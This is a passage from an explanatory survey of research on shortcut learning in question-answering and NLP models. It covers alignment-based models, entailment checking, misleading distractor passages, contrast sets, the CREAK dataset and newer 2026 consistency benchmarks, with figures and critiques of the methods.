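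The size of the drop isn't the best measure, since a model can have a small drop because it started low. A BERT model that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples scored 92.4 on ordinary SQuAD and 72.5 on addOneSent, where the alignment system scored 72.8. Someone who expected mostly ordinary questions would have preferred that BERT model. The case for alignment is stronger if nobody has trained for the kind of attack used.

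### Declining to answer

Visible scores also allow a system to decline a question when the support is weak. Chen and Durrett tried two ways to do this. The first is a hard rule that a question piece containing a named entity can match only a passage piece with exactly the same entity. "Super Bowl 50" could then never match "Champ Bowl", and in the invented example the system would choose the correct alignment. The rule raised F1 on the adversarial items from 62.8 (the addOneSent score) to 71.4. But the system could answer only 60% of the questions, partly because the passage graph sometimes had no path from the right entity to the answer.

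The second method, the worst alignment gap, is more flexible. It measures how far each chosen match scores below S_max, the highest score of any possible match for the question. If any chosen match falls too far below S_max, the system declines to answer. When both methods answered 60% of the questions, this one had a higher F1 than the entity rule.

The formula printed in the paper is g = min (S_max − S(q, c)), taken over the matches in the alignment. The minimum must be a mistake, because it selects the best match rather than the worst. In the invented example, S_max is 8, so the misleading alignment has gaps of 0, 0 and 6, and the correct one has gaps of 3, 3 and 1. Under the printed formula they score 0 and 1, which makes the misleading alignment look safer. With a maximum they score 6 and 3, and a threshold of 4 would reject only the misleading one.

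Some of the improvement comes from skipping hard questions, so Chen and Durrett had BERT skip the same number, choosing those where its confidence was lowest. This didn't work, because the answers BERT was most confident about were often wrong. The researchers suggest that BERT had learned to rely on overlapping words, and the misleading sentences contain many of them.

### How much the model explains

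Chen and Durrett describe the model as faithful by construction, meaning that the scores it displays determine its choice. This is true of the total score, which is the sum of the match scores. The scores make it easy to see that, on a question about Luther's 95 Theses, a very confident match between verbs forced the model to pair the Theses with Jeff Dean.

The individual scores are as opaque as BERT itself, because BERT processes the whole question and passage before the model compares any pieces. The score for "Super Bowl 50" and "Champ Bowl" may therefore depend on words elsewhere in the text. Chen and Durrett acknowledge this and suggest training the model to compare pieces more strictly. The last step is also opaque, since a separate BERT model extracts the answer from the chosen sentence. When they took the answer from the matched piece alone, F1 fell from 84.5 to 81.8 on ordinary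 SQuAD and from 50.5 to 46.7 on addSent, a fairly small loss in accuracy for a more transparent system.

Chen and Durrett also report that the model matched noun phrases well but verbs poorly. They left out HotpotQA because they considered it too different from SQuAD to be a realistic target. The experiments therefore show that alignment helps against misleading sentences, but not that it stops models from answering multi-hop questions without combining facts, the problem they had found in 2019.

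### Checking answers by entailment

Alignment requires every piece of the question to have a match, but these matches don't prove that the answer is correct. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) uses a stricter standard, entailment, which requires the passage to imply the answer. An ordinary model proposes an answer, and the system then checks it in three steps. First, a program turns the question and answer into a statement. Another program then rewrites the sentence containing the answer so that it makes sense alone, for instance by changing "The series" to "The series The Good Place". Finally, a separate model judges whether the rewritten sentence implies the statement.

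Ted Danson is the correct answer to the question of who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*. But the sentence says only that Danson's character, Michael, introduces a woman to the afterlife, and doesn't mention a bad guy. The checker rejects the answer, as it should if the aim is to give only answers that the text supports.

Chen and colleagues tested the checker on five datasets, with a question-answering model trained on one of them. When the model answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its F1 was 81.6. Combining its confidence with the checker's raised F1 to 87.1. But the checker needed training examples made from question-answering data; checkers trained only on standard entailment datasets did poorly when used alone.

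They also examined 300 cases in which the checker disagreed with the benchmark, 100 from each of three datasets. In 42 of the TriviaQA cases and 23 of the Natural Questions cases, the model had the right answer but the text didn't support it. The benchmark counts these answers as correct, so it rewards a model for answering without sufficient evidence. But many of the other disagreements were mistakes by the checker, including 68 of the 100 from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions.

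Entailment later became a common test of whether the sources an AI system cites support its statements. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which Chen co-wrote, calls entailment a "suboptimal proxy" for citation quality. It proposes an alternative that also considers the user's question and everything else the system retrieved.

### Skipping the fine-tuning

Durrett described a different approach in his 2024 lecture. He warned students that a better model trained on bad data will often still be vulnerable, and that training on Jia and Liang's sentences leaves a model open to other attacks. Most of the remedies he listed change the training data. One is to train a deliberately weak model first and give less weight to the examples that are easy for it, since those are the most likely to contain shortcuts. In work on entailment that he cited, this improved results on a test built to defeat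 shortcuts but lowered them on ordinary data.

He also raised the option of not training on the dataset. Fine-tuning teaches a model many of the shortcuts, he argued, and a GPT model used without it can do very well because it hasn't overfitted to any one dataset. If he is right, skipping fine-tuning would avoid much of the problem that sub-part alignment addressed. But a misleading passage could still cause a model that was never trained on SQuAD to answer incorrectly.

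Plausible distractors did lower the scores of large language models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four fake paragraphs that formed a plausible alternative chain lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, most of them from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 on MuSiQue normally, 85.0 with a random document added, and 37.4 with a distractor written to resemble the question. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell less, from 85.0 to 64.3.

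Lee and colleagues then trained a small model with a reward for identifying helpful information in its reasoning, which is similar to Chen and Durrett's emphasis on support. With hard distractors, the model's average over 11 tests rose from 24.6 to 33.4. A model rewarded only for correct answers averaged 31.5 but did slightly better on MuSiQue.

Newer models seem to cope better, as the 2026 models did with the false trails in REALHOP.

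In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguish misleading text that is true but about something else from text that is false about the subject of the question. If the question is about California's minimum wage in 2015, the first kind might give the 2016 wage and the second a false wage for 2015. They gave these passages to six open models of modest size, which answered without step-by-step reasoning, and counted how often each model abandoned an answer it had got right without any passage.

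| Passages given | True but about something else | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage only | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading and correct passages | 0.9% | 21.0% |

The "Champ Bowl" sentence is most like the first kind shown alongside the correct passage, and the models almost never went wrong in that case. This supports Durrett's argument, although the test was in some ways easier than adversarial SQuAD because the passages were single statements and the models already knew the answers. False statements remained a serious problem, especially when they came before the correct passage. In that order, the models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% when the correct passage came first.

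Even irrelevant text can do some harm. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered a model's score for "Berlin". They traced part of the effect in five older open models to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Stopping about ten heads per model from attending to the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average.

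Declining to answer also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues told their models to use only passages relevant to the question and otherwise to abstain. When the models had only a true but irrelevant passage, this instruction cut misleading wrong answers from 29.3% to 15.1% but raised abstentions from 12.2% to 77.9%. When they had only the correct passage, it lowered their accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%.

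## Contrast sets: testing a model with small edits

Sentence-factored models and misleading sentences added to a passage can reveal different kinds of shortcuts, but a researcher has to suspect a shortcut before choosing the test. Contrast sets are designed to catch shortcuts that nobody has identified. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed adding them to ordinary test sets. Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute for AI led the project with 25 co-authors, who included Sihao Chen but not Jifan Chen or Durrett. Durrett later used the method in his own dataset, and he and Jifan Chen taught it to students.

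A contrast set is a test item together with slightly edited versions of it, whose correct answers usually differ from the original's. In one example, a passage states that the White House has been the home of every US president since John Adams. The original question asks whether the president lives in the White House, and the answer is yes. The edited question asks whether George Washington lived there, and the answer is no, because Washington was president before Adams. A model passes the set only if it gets every item right, and its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes.

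### Why the answer has to change

Suppose a model has learned that film reviews starting with "Hardly" are negative. One review in the study begins "Hardly one to be faulted for his ambition" and then complains that the film adds up to very little. The edited version keeps the opening but praises the film. The model would label both reviews negative and get the edited one wrong.

The same argument works for any rule that uses only features the edit doesn't change. Let s(x) be the features of item x that the rule uses, and let x' be the edited item. Then s(x') = s(x), so the rule gives both items the same answer. Their correct answers differ, so the rule can get at most one right. A model that relied entirely on such rules could get half the items right and still have a contrast consistency of 0, which is why the sets are scored as a whole.

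The person making the edit doesn't need to know what s is. This is the main advantage over collecting more test questions, which would contain the same patterns as the old ones. In both the training and test data of SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the first sentence implies the second.

Gardner and colleagues also formally define a contrast set for x as any sample from {(x', y') : d(x, x') < ε}, where y' is the correct answer to x', d measures how different two items are, and ε is a small limit. They don't specify d for text and rely on experts to judge whether an edit is small.

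Adversarial examples are almost the reverse of contrast sets. An attacker edits the input to change the model's answer without changing the correct answer, as with the "Champ Bowl" sentence. Contrast sets instead detect when a model's answer stays the same but should change. A model that always answers "yes" would withstand any adversarial attack on a question whose answer is yes, but it would fail the White House set.

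### Writing the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets, because they know best what it should test. Crowd workers may not understand that purpose well enough. The builders should first list the abilities involved, then sample items from the test set and edit them with that list in mind. Software can paraphrase a question, but it usually can't make an edit that changes the answer unless it can already do the task.

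The writers also shouldn't check a model's answers as they work. If they kept only the edits that BERT got wrong, the test would measure BERT's weaknesses, and a different model might score well without being better at the task. Gardner and colleagues allow trying a model on a few early edits to find out which abilities are worth testing, but want this kept separate from writing the actual test set.

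Researchers who knew the material well wrote up to about 1,000 edited items per dataset for ten existing datasets. Most items took one to three minutes to write, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Sentence parsing items took 10 to 15 minutes each because few sentences could be edited in the right way and each edit required new grammatical labels.

DROP, for example, is a dataset about numbers and the order of events, and its crowd workers had left several patterns in it. The most common answer to "How many" questions was 2, and questions about which event came first usually followed the order of the paragraph. The researchers swapped the order of events in the question or passage, changed the events' dates, replaced words such as "shortest" with "longest", and added steps of reasoning.

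### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues trained a leading model of the time on each original training set, then tested it on the original and edited items. Scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The table shows five of them.

| Dataset | Sets | Edited items | Original score | Score on edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (numbers and order of events) | 623 | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
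| Quoref (who or what a word refers to) | 415 | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 70 | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| IMDb (positive or negative reviews) | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| English sentence parsing | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The DROP and Quoref scores are F1. When consistency is calculated, an answer on either dataset counts as correct if its F1 is above 0.8. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

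The edited items might have been harder than the originals. To check this, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and 100 edited ones from each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against a claim), 3.0 on ROPES (applying a described cause to a new situation) and 6.8 on Quoref. The model's score fell by 15.1 points on Quoref, so greater difficulty could explain nearly half of that drop, but much less of the drops on the other three datasets.

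There was no such check for DROP, which had the largest fall in performance, and some of its edits did make the questions more complex. But the DROP model scored highest on those edits. In a sample of 100 edited items, its F1 was 67.5 where the edit added a step, 53.2 where it reversed the meaning and 47.3 where it reordered events. The low score on reordered events is what one would expect if the model had learned to follow the order of the paragraph, though it comes from only 25 items.

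BoolQ had no human check either, and one of its printed examples looks wrong. The passage about *The Fate of the Furious* mentions a ninth and a tenth film still to come, which would make this one the eighth. The edited question asks whether it is the first of multiple movies, and the listed answer is true. A single mistake like this makes a model that answers every question correctly fail the whole contrast set.

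### How set size affects consistency

Consistency falls as sets get bigger, even if a model's accuracy stays the same. If a model gets 80% of items right and its errors are independent, it will get every item right in about 51% of three-item sets (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 26% of six-item sets. BoolQ's sets average nearly six items, including the original, while IMDb's have two, so comparing BoolQ's consistency of 59.0 with IMDb's 77.8 is misleading. If every BoolQ set were of average size, independent errors would have given a consistency of only about 17%, so the model's errors must have been concentrated in certain sets.

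For pairs, the same calculation can indicate whether a model is ignoring the edit:

- On IMDb, independent errors would give 0.938 × 0.842 ≈ 79%, almost the same as the actual 77.8%. Here consistency adds little to the two accuracy scores.
- On parsing, they would give 0.647 × 0.460 ≈ 30%, well above the actual 17.3%. The parser got exactly one sentence right in 64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3 ≈ 76% of pairs.

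The parser had to identify which word a phrase modifies. The phrase starting with "with" modifies "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but modifies "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Gardner and colleagues conclude that, for a given combination of verb, noun and preposition, the parser almost always attached the phrase to the same word, regardless of the words that followed. An ordinary test would probably have missed this, since any particular combination is rare.

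### Shortcuts that survive the edit

In his 2024 lecture, Durrett said that minimal edits control for "pretty much all of the possible shortcuts that apply to the original". He argued that data written to break one misleading pattern may bring out another, but a small edit that changes the answer can break many at once.

This is true of shortcuts that depend on the unedited words, but a shortcut that depends on the edited words can still work. In the "Hardly" review, the edit also changed "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones and "fails miserably" to "creates a deep connection". A model that only counted pleasant and unpleasant words would probably label both versions correctly. The White House set has a similar weakness. Its passage mentions the president but not George Washington, so a model could pass by answering "yes" only when the passage mentions the person in the question.

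Gardner and colleagues take the high consistency on IMDb as a sign that models already handle such reviews fairly well. It might equally mean that counting words is enough for many of the edited reviews.

They accept that a contrast set can expose a model's failures but can't show that it has none, since nobody can write every possible edit of an item. The experts who choose the edits may also overlook ones that a particular model would fail. High consistency is therefore weaker evidence than low consistency.

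Durrett also listed contrast sets among the data that could be added to training. Gardner and colleagues kept theirs out of training, because a model might learn new simple rules from the edits. Anyone who trains on contrast sets needs a different kind of test to tell whether the model has improved.

### True and false claims in CREAK

Durrett used contrast sets with Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *CREAK*, a dataset of about 13,000 true and false claims. Judging most of the claims takes both knowledge of a person or thing and common sense. For example, the claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick is true, because he is good at it and people can teach what they are good at.

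For the contrast set, the researchers took 100 claims and wrote a true and a false version of each, changing as little as possible. Guessing would therefore score 50%. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on CREAK.

| Model | Ordinary test | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model that sees only which words occur | 60.3 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa Base (a version of BERT with improved training) | 71.6 | 56.0 |
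| RoBERTa Large | 80.3 | 61.5 |
| T5-3B (a model with three billion parameters) | 85.1 | 70.0 |
| RoBERTa Large with passages from Wikipedia | 84.3 | 70.0 |

People averaged 92.2% on the original 200 contrast claims and 96.3% on a sample of ordinary claims. Onoe and colleagues enlarged the contrast set to 500 claims in November 2021.

The simple model's result supports Durrett's claim about minimal edits. Onoe and colleagues had found 14 words that indicated the answer more often than chance would predict, such as "and" in true claims and "not" and "only" in false ones. A model that used only words beat guessing by about ten points on ordinary claims, but did no better than guessing on the contrast set, within the margin of error for 200 claims.

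The larger models did better on both tests, which Onoe and colleagues attribute to the models' greater knowledge. But they report accuracy rather than consistency, so it isn't clear how often a model judged both versions correctly. T5-3B's 70% accuracy on pairs could mean that it judged both versions correctly in anywhere from 40% to 70% of them.

### A course project on shortcuts

Kaj Bostrom, Chen and Durrett turned the search for shortcuts into a student project. Students in UT Austin's *CS371N Natural Language Processing* could choose it as their final assignment in autumn 2023. Those who did trained ELECTRA-small, a small relative of BERT, typically on SQuAD, HotpotQA or one of two entailment datasets. The supplied code should produce a SQuAD model with an F1 of about 86, so students started with a model that scored well on the usual measure.

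Students then had to find out what was wrong with the model. They could use published contrast sets or write a small set themselves. Other options were adversarial examples, a sentence-factored model for multi-hop questions, models that saw only the question or only the passage, and a statistical search for words that give away the answer. Students also had to find rules that described a whole class of errors, rather than just list examples.

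In the second half, they tried to fix the problem, for instance by focusing training on difficult examples or by using a weak model to identify the shortcuts. UT Austin warned them that their score on the ordinary test was unlikely to rise much, and advised them to look for gains on hard examples or unfamiliar data. The fix didn't have to work, as long as they could analyze why it had failed.

### Close variants in 2026

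Researchers now apply similar tests to much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions about text or images, grouped into 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly four times.

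The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed 85.8% of families on average. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. A model that was right 97% of the time with independent errors would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶), so the leading models' errors were evidently concentrated in a minority of families.

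Kelly and colleagues did not follow the advice to keep models out of the process. They accepted an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This excluded questions that were too easy, but the scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions.

The test also measures more than shortcuts. A model can fail a family because it answers the same question differently on different attempts, which no contrast set would detect. And 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting or mislocating objects, which make a model fail an image's variants whether or not it has learned a shortcut.

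The exam improves on the 2020 contrast sets by keeping most of its questions private. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, puts the number at 432 of 544. Gardner and colleagues released their sets publicly, so developers may since have trained models on them, deliberately or not.

It is also unclear how well people would score under the same rules. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the five best models.

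*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about human performance. The study edited single words in everyday cause-and-effect problems to change the correct answer, much as a contrast set does. People and language models failed in similar ways, often on the same kinds of problem. Inattention can't fully explain the human errors, because people who answered wrongly the first time were 3.84 times as likely to answer wrongly the second time. A model that fails after a small edit may therefore be making a mistake that many people would make too. Gardner and colleagues' human check could not have revealed this, because the researchers took it themselves.
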